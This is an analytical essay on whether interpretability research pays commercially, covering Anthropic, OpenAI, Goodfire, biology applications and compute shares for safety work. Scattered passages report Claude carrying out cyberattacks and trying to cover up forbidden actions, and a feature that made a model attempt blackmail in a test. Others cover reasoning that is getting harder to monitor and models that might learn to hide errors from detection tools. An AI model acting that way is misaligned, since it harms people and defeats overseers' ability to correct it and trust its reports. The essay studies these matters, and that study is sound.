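Some AI safety researchers agree that interpretability will make models better and cheaper, but this worries them. A company that understands its models' faults can build a stronger model sooner, which pushes its competitors to develop theirs faster. In these researchers' view, executives are presenting capability work, meaning research that makes AI more powerful, as safety work.

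Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a version of this argument in 2023. The usual example is induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern they have seen earlier in the text. Anthropic described them in its early interpretability research. In 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues were trying to build a better language model, and they used a test based on induction heads to help design H3, an alternative to the standard type.

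Amodei's plans give the critics some support. He wrote that his hoped-for "brain scan" of a model would reveal tendencies to lie and seek power, as well as the model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses". A developer would want to correct the weaknesses. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on recent interpretability research, likewise describes the eventual aim as "more performant, reliable, and aligned AI", without distinguishing among the three.

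The main reply, from Sharkey and colleagues, is that developers don't need to understand models to make them more capable, while understanding does help with control, monitoring and trust. The history of the field so far supports them. Models improved enormously during years when researchers could explain very little about how they worked internally, so interpretability must have contributed little.

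Cheaper filters also make it easier for a company to keep its safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues say the cost and refusal rate of the 2025 system limited how widely Anthropic could use it. A manager under pressure to cut costs is more likely to keep a filter that adds less than 1% to the bill than one that adds 24%.

The reply is less convincing for diagnosis, because the same tool can serve both safety and capabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability startup, analyse the internals of its models as part of an outside safety assessment. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the main objective is to monitor and debug training runs. Debugging could reveal that a model is learning to deceive, but it could also rescue an expensive training run for a more powerful model. If executives are right that better diagnosis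 will bring a large commercial advantage, they can't easily argue that its effect on capabilities will be negligible.

### The 2027 goal and Anthropic's new priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published its new priorities, which put near-term safety work first. Lindsey's reasons for the change also affect the commercial value of the research.

Companies may come to need interpretability more, partly because a cheap alternative is getting worse. They have been able to catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, companies will have to get more of their information from models' activations, even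 if interpretability tools don't improve.

Claude's own misbehaviour is another reason to do interpretability research. Lindsey lists cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has to find out why these happened and explain it to the public. Such investigations earn nothing directly, but they could limit the damage to a company whose customers chose it partly for its reputation for safety.

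The team found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although as recently as May it considered natural language autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring. The team says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's goal that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The deadline could mean the start of 2027, which was four weeks away when Anthropic published the update, or the end of that year. In earlier tests, auditors had uncovered a planted motivation by tracing it back to the training data. Without that data, auditors succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, even with natural language autoencoders. The new priorities may improve the company's chances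 of meeting the later deadline, because a monitor can catch a problem without a full explanation of the model. Those priorities do less to advance Amodei's hope of putting bounds on a model's errors.

A recent result could make a complete account of a model more practical. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neural networks are much more orderly than researchers had believed. In preliminary work on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of neurons' activations) have one main function. If he is right, a company might be able to read many neurons directly, without first training an expensive autoencoder, which would make diagnosis cheaper.

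Staff at OpenAI greeted the claim as a historic discovery, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls it an important update that doesn't mean interpretability is about to be solved. Even with a reliable label for every neuron, engineers would have to work out how thousands of neurons combine to produce a particular mistake.

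## Selling scientific discoveries and interpretability tools

Interpretability can save a company money on its own models by making filters cheaper and repairs faster. It could also bring in revenue if the company used it to extract a scientific discovery from a model or sold the tools to other developers. Amodei touched on both possibilities in his 2025 essay, which discussed DNA and protein models and mentioned that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups.

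### How a discovery would come out of a model

Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, learned from DNA roughly as a language model learns from text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the training data contained 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from organisms of every kind. A model that predicts DNA well has learned regularities in it, and biologists may not have described some of them.

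To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and see where in a genome each feature is active. They compare those places with existing annotations, which mark known genes and other landmarks. If a feature matches a landmark, the researchers know what it responds to. A feature that is consistently active where the annotations are blank may be a discovery or a quirk of the data, and telling which usually takes a laboratory experiment.

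Goodfire, the interpretability startup, trained the autoencoder for Evo 2. Some of the autoencoder's features matched the boundaries of genes' coding regions, and others matched sites where proteins attach to switch genes on or off. Goodfire and Arc Institute rank features from 100 bacterial genomes by F1 score in Arc's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, and many score very high. An F1 score is high only when a feature finds most examples of a landmark with few false alarms. On human DNA, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found Evo 2's features more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests.

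One feature was active in prophages, which are viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. Microbiologists want to find prophages partly because they can help antibiotic resistance spread. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It identified them cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. The feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, an existing tool, scored about 0.79.

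A microbiologist looking for prophages has little reason to pay for the feature. The commercially valuable features would be the ones that don't match anything biologists already know, and these are the hardest to check.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's best-known discovery came from Pleiades, a model built by the neuroscience company Prima Mente. Prima Mente trained it on human DNA and methylation, chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The blood samples came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

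*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire's researchers worked out what the classifier relied on. Probes showed that Pleiades's last layer held information about the methylation and length of each fragment, but not whether the classifier used it. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's.

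They then tested the idea without using Pleiades. Seven measurements of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome gave them 2,478 candidate features. They kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data, and used them to build a simple classifier. They built other classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, and tested them all on 25 people from a separate group.

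Each score below is an AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and a score of 0.78 would mean ranking about 122 of them correctly.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
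|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Of the three, fragment length did best on its own, but the intervals overlap so much that its lead could be due to chance. The combined classifier was no better than guessing on Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it hadn't simply learned to detect any damaged brain. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may still reflect the way the data were collected rather than the disease, and that establishing a biological mechanism will take experiments. Validation in larger groups is under way.

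Goodfire's funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. That is generous for a result tested on 25 people. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to look for early tumours, so somebody could have tried it on Alzheimer's without examining a model's internals. Interpretability gave Goodfire a reason to try it before other ideas, which is useful when a laboratory has more ideas than it can afford to test.

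### Genetic variants and proteins

Goodfire has much bigger numbers from its work with the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. When doctors sequence a sick child's DNA, they look up the child's variants in ClinVar, a public database. ClinVar lists roughly 2 million of its 4.2 million variants as having uncertain significance, which gives the doctors little to act on.

Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports that a probe trained on Evo 2's activations separated harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.997 on a set of 839,000. Other probes estimate which biological functions a variant disrupts, and a language model turns their scores into an explanation. An AI judge gave these explanations an average of 3.8 out of 5 on 154 well-studied variants, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without Evo 2.

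The results have already influenced at least one entry. According to an account reproduced in Simplify's *Goodfire*, a company profile on a jobs site, the system ranked a variant in the gene MEPE highly, which prompted a review of the evidence. The variant was then reclassified from "uncertain significance" to "likely pathogenic", with a link to hearing loss. That could help families get a diagnosis. But the probes can find only mechanisms that biologists have already named, as Goodfire notes, so they are a better way to apply existing knowledge, not a way to extract new knowledge.

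The strongest laboratory results have come from work on proteins, but they did not depend on interpreting a model's features. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, released a protein model called ESMC and an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences, arranged using 16,384 features from the model. Biohub also designed new proteins to attach to five targets in cancer and immunology, and 36% to 88% of its compact designs did so in the laboratory. Those designs came from ESMFold2, a companion model that uses ESMC's activations directly, so nobody had to know what the activations meant.

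The case for the atlas is stronger with TMEM65, a protein linked to mitochondrial disease whose function was unknown. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido of Biohub says the atlas showed that it resembled proteins that move ions across membranes. Laboratory studies have found that TMEM65 exchanges sodium and calcium. This agreement is a successful check on the atlas rather than a discovery that a company could have sold, because the experiments were separate work.

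In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same features to predict what kind of reaction an enzyme carries out. Their classifier was right for 78.9% of test proteins when it used only which features were active, and for 85.6% when it also used the strength of each feature. BLASTp, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, was right for 80.5%. The features were most helpful for the 123 proteins, out of 974, for which BLASTp found no match. For 62.1% of these, the right answer was among the classifier's top five predictions.

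The five methods they compared did not include a probe on ESMC's original activations, the simpler method that has outperformed features elsewhere. They also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes, but found them by matching keywords in database entries rather than by reading features. These candidates have not yet been tested in experiments.

A model may also contain less useful knowledge than its owners hope. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of their features matched entries in biological databases, so the models had learned a lot of organised biology. But they contained very little about which genes control which others. Even with data from several tissues, he found such information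 for only 5 of 48 proteins that regulate genes. A drug company needs to know what will happen if it blocks a gene, and it can't learn that just from seeing which genes are active together.

### Who would pay for a discovery

Prima Mente is the clearest example of a customer with a reason to pay. Goodfire says Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could validate particular ones and move towards FDA approval.

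Suppose a diagnostics company has 40 candidate signals, and testing each one on new patients costs $500,000. Testing them all would cost $20 million. If interpretability picks out five that include the right one, the company spends $2.5 million and saves $17.5 million. If the right one is among the other 35, the company has spent $2.5 million and only ruled out five signals. How much it should pay for the analysis therefore depends on how often such picks include the right signal, and there are too few cases so far to estimate that.

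Other possible customers can get Goodfire's variant predictions and Biohub's models and atlas online for free. Drug companies may still pay for work on their private models, but public tools limit what anyone can charge for anything else.

None of the models examined in these studies belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI. Their clearest role has been supplying the language models that describe the findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generates the explanations for Goodfire's genetic variants, and Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5 generated the descriptions of all 16,384 ESMC features. This fits how the companies already earn money, but the sums are tiny. If Anthropic earned two cents per explanation, all 4.2 million variants would bring in $84,000.

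### What Goodfire sells, and to whom

Goodfire sells interpretability itself. It raised a $7 million seed round in 2024. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, in a round led by Menlo Ventures, which also backs Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic was not among the investors named in that round, though the list ended with "and others".

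By November 2026, Goodfire's apparent value had risen much further. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches.

These figures measure what investors and a possible buyer expected. Goodfire has not published its revenue. At 20 times annual sales, a $1.25 billion valuation would imply sales of $62.5 million a year, but investors often pay for a young company's research team and prospects long before it has sales on that scale.

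The organisations that Goodfire and its partners name give a better idea of demand, although a "partner" may not be paying.

| Organisation | What Goodfire provided | Evidence of a commercial relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Arc Institute | Features from Evo 2 | A research collaboration |
| Prima Mente | The Alzheimer's analysis and advice on improving the model | Goodfire presents it as a customer |
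| Mayo Clinic | Predictions for genetic variants | A research collaboration |
| Microsoft | Not specified | Goodfire names it as a partner |
| Rakuten | Detection of personal data in several languages | A business use, at an undisclosed price |
| Baseten | Monitors for the AI models it hosts | A joint product for a few early customers |

The work for Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, is the closest to an ordinary business purchase. A company that passes customers' messages through a model may need to remove names, addresses and phone numbers. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists the Rakuten project among the examples in a talk by Goodfire's Mark Bissell. He contrasted working directly on a model's internals with the high cost of using a second model as a judge. Anthropic's filter saves money in the same way.

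Goodfire began selling a more general version in October 2026. Its monitors read an AI agent's activations as it works and send only suspicious steps to a larger model. According to an account reproduced by Simplify, 2% to 5% of steps are sent on, and Goodfire claims this can cut the cost of monitoring by 90% or more. A day later, Baseten, which runs openly available models for businesses, announced that it would build the monitors into its service over several months. Baseten was still looking for early partners, so the announcement is better evidence of what it expects customers to want than of what they have bought.

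Goodfire's main product is a platform for examining and changing models, first called Ember and now Silico. Customers have to request access, and Goodfire says it works "deeply and selectively" with a few of them, so its researchers evidently still do much of the work. This can be a good business, but it grows more slowly than selling software that customers can use without help.

In November 2026, OpenAI decided to let Goodfire examine its models as an outside assessor. This is better evidence of demand than a funding round, because OpenAI is a demanding user with its own interpretability researchers. But neither company has published a fee. The arrangement is also awkward for an independent assessment, because OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire and one of OpenAI's main competitors owns shares in Goodfire.

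OpenAI may have wanted the researchers as much as the product. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* notes that Nick Cammarata, whose claim about orderly neurons OpenAI's staff greeted warmly, was studying neurons at OpenAI in 2023. If OpenAI was willing to pay $5 billion for researchers like him to investigate its own agents, that supports the case for using interpretability inside a frontier company, but it is much weaker evidence that outside customers will buy interpretability from one.

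### Why Anthropic would invest instead of selling the tools itself

Amodei gave a safety reason for the investment in Goodfire. In SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), he calls mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, and does not mention a financial return. He already had ties to Goodfire, whose chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had commented on drafts of Amodei's essay that same month.

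The likely return is small anyway. If Anthropic supplied $5 million of the $50 million and later sold its shares for ten times as much, the $45 million gain would equal about 0.3% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic sold the tools itself, it would have to bring in about $163 million every six months to add 1% to that revenue, more than Goodfire raised in its largest funding round. An Anthropic manager could reasonably decide that the same engineers would earn the company more by improving Claude.

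Anthropic would also find the tools harder to sell than Goodfire does. The tools require access to a model's activations, which Goodfire's customers can provide because they train their own models or run open ones. Claude's customers receive only text. Giving them Claude's activations might make Claude easier to copy and its safeguards easier to defeat. Anthropic could offer to examine customers' own models instead, but a company like Prima Mente might not want to share its most valuable asset, its model, with a much larger AI developer.

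Goodfire can also try things that Anthropic has reasons to avoid, such as training models on interpretability readings. Goodfire reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations, or made-up statements, by using interpretability during training. If this proves safe, Anthropic can adopt the method. If the model has only learned to hide its errors from the tool that detects them, Anthropic can find that out without damaging Claude. There is no evidence that Anthropic invested in Goodfire for this reason, but it would be a sensible reason to do so.

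However, a minority stake doesn't give Anthropic control over who uses the results. Goodfire publishes much of its research and now works inside OpenAI, so what it learns there could help Anthropic's strongest competitor.

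## Whether the advantage can be kept from rivals

Anthropic can't stop Goodfire from helping OpenAI, and it gives away much of its own interpretability research. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the "unique advantage" Amodei promised in 2025. In the same passage, he urged competitors to invest in interpretability. If they all did and succeeded, interpretability would no longer give Anthropic a unique advantage.

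The passage makes more sense as a threat. A company with no interest in interpretability for its own sake might still fund it to avoid losing customers to Anthropic. The threat works if rivals fund the research, even though Anthropic would then lose the advantage Amodei described.

### A two-company example

In a hypothetical example, two companies sell similar models to the same customers, and interpretability research costs each company $10 million. If only one company invests, it takes $30 million of business from the other. If both invest, neither takes any.

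| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A: −10, B: −10 | A: +20, B: −30 |
| **A does not invest** | A: −30, B: +20 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B stays out, A makes 20 by investing and nothing by staying out. If B invests, A loses 10 by investing and 30 by staying out. So A is better off investing whether or not B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both invest and each loses 10, although they would have lost nothing if neither had invested.

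The shareholders of the two companies have lost 20 between them. But someone who wants more interpretability research for safety reasons has got 20 worth of it, half of it paid for by the rival. Amodei could therefore welcome this outcome even though it costs his company money.

Now suppose that a company that invests also publishes its methods, which the other can copy for 1. If A invests, B pays 1 to copy rather than lose 30. A wins no customers and ends at minus 10, while B ends at minus 1. A would have done better to do nothing, and so would B in A's place. Neither company now has a commercial reason to invest, so each waits for the other and neither develops the methods. A's research also no longer threatens B, which can copy it cheaply.

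A delay in copying can give both companies a reason to invest again. Suppose the 30 that A would take from B comes in at 10 a year for three years, and A stops gaining as soon as B catches up. If B needs 18 months to copy the methods, A takes 15 and, after its investment of 10, makes a profit of 5. B loses 15 and pays 1 for the copy, so it would have lost less by investing 10 at the start. But if both invest, each is back at minus 10. With a lead of less than a year, A wouldn't recover its costs.

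A can also profit without any lead over B if the research cuts A's own costs, as Anthropic's probe did for screening requests. If a method saves 12 for any company that uses it, A gains 2 after paying for the research, even if B copies the method immediately. B gains 11, so A might wish that B had gone first, but A is still better off than if nobody had done the research.

### What Anthropic gives away

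In January 2025, three months before Amodei's essay, researchers at Anthropic and its competitor Google DeepMind co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey and colleagues, helping each other decide what to work on.

Anthropic has kept publishing interpretability research since the essay. At the start of December 2026, its *Research* page listed 35 posts on interpretability. It also releases early results and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

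One of these, by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, dealt with features that look alike but have different effects. Two features responded to the word "green" and to similar texts. Turning one down changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while turning down the other left the answer unchanged. The researchers could distinguish such features better by checking which later features each one was connected to. The one that had no effect on the grass question was connected mainly to features for the codes programmers use to specify colours.

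They used the same check on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of them led the model to attempt blackmail in a test scenario when turned up. OpenAI can't use that feature, because it is part of Claude. But it can use the check, which is more valuable, to look for a similar feature in its own models.

Anthropic releases working tools as well as descriptions of them. Its Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced an improved version and released the code, a set of trained lenses, and an online demonstration. The demonstration runs on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which also sells AI models. The new lens uses an improvement from the R-lens, a separately published variant, so Anthropic's researchers also benefit when others publish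 their refinements.

Anthropic does not publish Claude itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders on three Claude models but released trained ones only for other companies' open models. Publishing one for Claude Opus 4.6 would mean publishing two slightly altered copies of the model, which Anthropic charges customers to use.

### What a rival can't copy from a paper

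A rival that reads one of these papers still needs a model to work on and people who know how to do the work. To build a good monitor, it also needs examples of what customers and attackers type. Copying therefore costs more than a tenth of the original price, the figure used in the example.

These requirements are a serious obstacle for a small startup, but Amodei was addressing OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both train their own frontier models and can read the activations. They also have many users, so they don't need Anthropic's data to learn how people misuse a chatbot.

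Skilled staff are harder to get, and OpenAI was apparently prepared to pay a great deal for them. During OpenAI's talks with Goodfire in 2026, Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. For more than $5 billion, OpenAI would also have acquired Goodfire's software and customer relationships, but it would hardly have considered paying so much if it could get everything it needed from published papers.

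The talks did not produce a sale. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several competing AI developers than if it gave one of them exclusive use of its work.

Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, so even the company with the best interpretability team can't keep what that team knows to itself for long. In June 2025 Dan Mossing was a senior author of an OpenAI paper on why models go wrong. Less than a year later he co-wrote Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. Bilal Chughtai worked on *Open Problems* while at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and by December 2025 he was helping write Google DeepMind's new research strategy.

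### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done since the essay

The OpenAI paper from June 2025, by Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues, examined how a model trained to give bad answers on one narrow subject, such as car maintenance, can start to misbehave on unrelated ones. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly influenced this behaviour. That November, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the parameters were zero. The models had so few connections that it was easier to trace how they carried out simple tasks.

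Google DeepMind's team shifted to more practical work during 2025 but kept giving tools away. In December, the month it announced the shift, it released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. In 2026 it published research on probes for detecting misuse of Gemini.

Both companies presented this work as a contribution to safety and to understanding models, and neither cited competition with Anthropic as the reason. Nanda, Smith and colleagues write about choosing problems according to their "comparative advantage", meaning the safety problems that interpretability researchers are best placed to solve.

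There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced what Google DeepMind works on. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the Google DeepMind team announced its new strategy, Neel Nanda described the case studies that had shaped his thinking, beginning with Anthropic's discovery that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Nanda was learning from a competitor's published results, as one would expect if Anthropic's research is a public good, but this doesn't show that Google DeepMind was afraid of losing customers.

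OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire in November 2026 looks more like a response to pressure from several directions. Goodfire's researchers will work mainly to benefit OpenAI's own staff, but will also publish their findings. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that independent assessments would give the public a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk. It also cited its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies to the US government. California had just sued OpenAI over its agents' behaviour.

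thezvi points to a more direct influence from Anthropic. After Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do likewise. OpenAI didn't mention this promise when it announced the November agreements, and thezvi thinks they fall short of it. Still, this is a case of a rival publicly promising to match Anthropic on safety. The promise was about outside evaluators, though, and Altman didn't say he was worried about losing banks or hospitals to Claude.

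None of this shows that Amodei's appeal caused anyone to invest. OpenAI had extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 by June 2024, and Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope that summer, so both might have continued without it. OpenAI was investigating its own security breaches when it held talks with Goodfire, and that would have been reason enough for the talks. The commentator Dubach similarly argues in *Two Anthropics* that rivals who adopted safety policies after Anthropic might have ended up with similar ones anyway, because the companies faced the same regulatory pressure.

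### Why Amodei may have written the passage

Amodei may simply have expected interpretability to make money. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he said the research still had no commercial application but would probably get one, and that Anthropic was "doing some early betas with it". He didn't say what Anthropic was testing or with whom. Five months later he had possible customers in mind, in industries that need explanations for decisions. He also had good reason to look for new sources of income. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February on the "incredible" pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values.

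A chief executive who expected to sell something unique would normally try to protect it, but Anthropic kept releasing methods and tools. Its investment in Goodfire was its first direct investment in another startup, but it was small, at $1 million or 2% of the funding round, according to IT之家. This suggests that Anthropic was not putting much effort into keeping the advantage "unique". The forecast could still be sincere, because a company can publish its methods and expect to profit from a head start.

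The 2024 interview better supports reading the passage as a safety argument in terms that rivals would respond to. Amodei told Fridman that Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which it sets an example and other companies feel they have to follow. His first illustration was interpretability, which he said some companies had taken up because Anthropic's work inspired them, and others because they didn't want to look less responsible. He acknowledged that this "takes away our competitive advantage", but said it was good for the wider system, and that Anthropic would then have to find something new that others weren't doing.

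This is the same outcome as in the two-company example, and Amodei described it as the goal. The advantage is supposed to be temporary, because its purpose is to make other companies invest. His essay fits this account, since it made the commercial threat while listing ways to speed up the research. He also hoped the disclosure rules he favoured would help companies "learn from each other". In August 2025, four months after the essay, Fortune (2025) reported that he was still promoting the race to the top and openly sharing Anthropic's interpretability research.

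If that was his aim, his openness weakened the threat. A rival with capable researchers could wait for Anthropic to publish and then copy the results, as company B does when copying costs 1. Amodei's other source of pressure, the fear of looking irresponsible, doesn't have this weakness, because a company without an interpretability team looks less responsible than Anthropic even if it could copy every paper.

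That fear also gives Anthropic something to gain from publicity, which is why the passage can be read as marketing. Amodei told Fridman that interpretability often attracts people to Anthropic, and that he encourages new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Good researchers are valuable even if interpretability never earns money. The essay also got Anthropic favourable attention from the business press. VentureBeat called Anthropic the leading AI lab focused on "interpretable" models and suggested that its competitive advantage might still be "budding". That description was generous, because Amodei's main complaint in the essay was that nobody could explain how models like Claude work.

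Some critics think Anthropic's safety arguments generally serve its own interests. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, argues that the company warns about open models because it wants to control the technology. The article also says that AI researchers discovered in 2026 that Anthropic was secretly limiting their work with its Fable 5 model, and that Anthropic then kept the limits but made them visible. If this is right, Anthropic is willing to restrict what others can do with its technology. That makes its openness about interpretability more striking, since it has given away tools for studying open models, which it is accused of trying to suppress.

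Publicity alone doesn't explain the release of those tools. A few memorable demonstrations like Golden Gate Claude would impress customers and recruits more than a set of trained lenses for Alibaba's model, and would help competitors much less.

Amodei could have had all of these motives at once. In October 2026 he defended Anthropic's record by listing decisions that had cost it money, such as delaying the release of its Mythos model. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei acknowledged people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The business analyst Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. On that view, Amodei could sincerely want more safety research and also want to win customers with it.

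The safety argument still explains the most, because it accounts for both the threat and the publishing, and Amodei had described the strategy before he wrote the essay. A commercial forecast explains why he promised an advantage, but not why he would help competitors catch up. The case for the commercial reading would be stronger if Anthropic withheld a useful method that it could safely publish, then sold the results to customers.

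## What the companies spend on interpretability

A company that expects interpretability to win customers should be willing to pay for it, so its budget is one way to check what its executives say. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't publish their interpretability budgets. Anthropic comes closest by disclosing how much of its research computing goes to safety work of all kinds. That figure and the company's share registration together give a rough upper limit on how much computing its interpretability researchers could be using.

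### One week of Anthropic's computing

On September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei called on AI companies to pace the frontier, Anthropic released figures meant to show outsiders how quickly AI development is moving. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

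Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work in one sample week, July 13 to 20, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of that safety work. Interpretability therefore received part of the 6%, but neither article gives a separate figure for it.

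Anthropic called the estimate conservative. It counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it also left out the computing that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers. The 6% therefore excludes the computing used when the probe that cut the classifiers' cost screens a customer's conversation, although it may include the research behind the probe.

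Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a frontier model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some of it relies more on human expertise. An interpretability researcher can spend a month working out what one group of features does while using very little computing, so safety's share of the staff could be well above 6%.

A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of computing and everything else uses 94. If a training run that accounts for 40 of those 94 units finishes and nothing replaces it for a week, safety's share rises to 10%, even though safety work still uses 6 units.

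News reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. Soni, Infobae, 凤凰网, Business Today and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* all describe it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing, which would mean it doesn't measure safety work. Ghaffary says in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

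The 12% is very probably a safety share. Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both numbers measure safety, and EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks after the others. The word "monitoring" is misleading, because the figures cover research and exclude the classifiers. If the 12% is a safety share, safety's share of the research that AI agents carried out was twice its share of research overall. Agents' research then used at most about half of the research computing, because 12% of half is already 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety received 4% of the rest.

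### How useful work can drop out of the count

Anthropic's rule for mixed work makes the commercial case harder to test. In tracing Claude's unexpected Russian replies to bad training data, its researchers learned something about how models represent their users and also helped fix a product. Anthropic could reasonably count that as capability work. The more directly interpretability work improves Claude, the more likely Anthropic is to leave it out of the safety figure, so the company could have a small safety share and still spend heavily on commercially useful interpretability.

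Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an even stricter rule, which would count any research that improves capability as capability work, regardless of its effect on safety. They also want AI companies to publish their computing shares regularly so that outsiders can check whether a promised slowdown is happening. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research and 4% for other research. That 4% is about 6% of the research total, close to what Anthropic reported.

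One of Dean and Larsen's suggestions would make it possible to estimate interpretability's share. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random, with each project's chance proportional to the computing it used. If 6 of the 30 were interpretability projects, the best estimate would be that interpretability used 20% of the computing outside capability research. The 95% interval would be wide, roughly 8% to 39%, but a new sample every two weeks would soon narrow it. They also want an outside auditor to verify the shares, and companies to publish them where false reporting carries penalties, such as in their financial disclosures.

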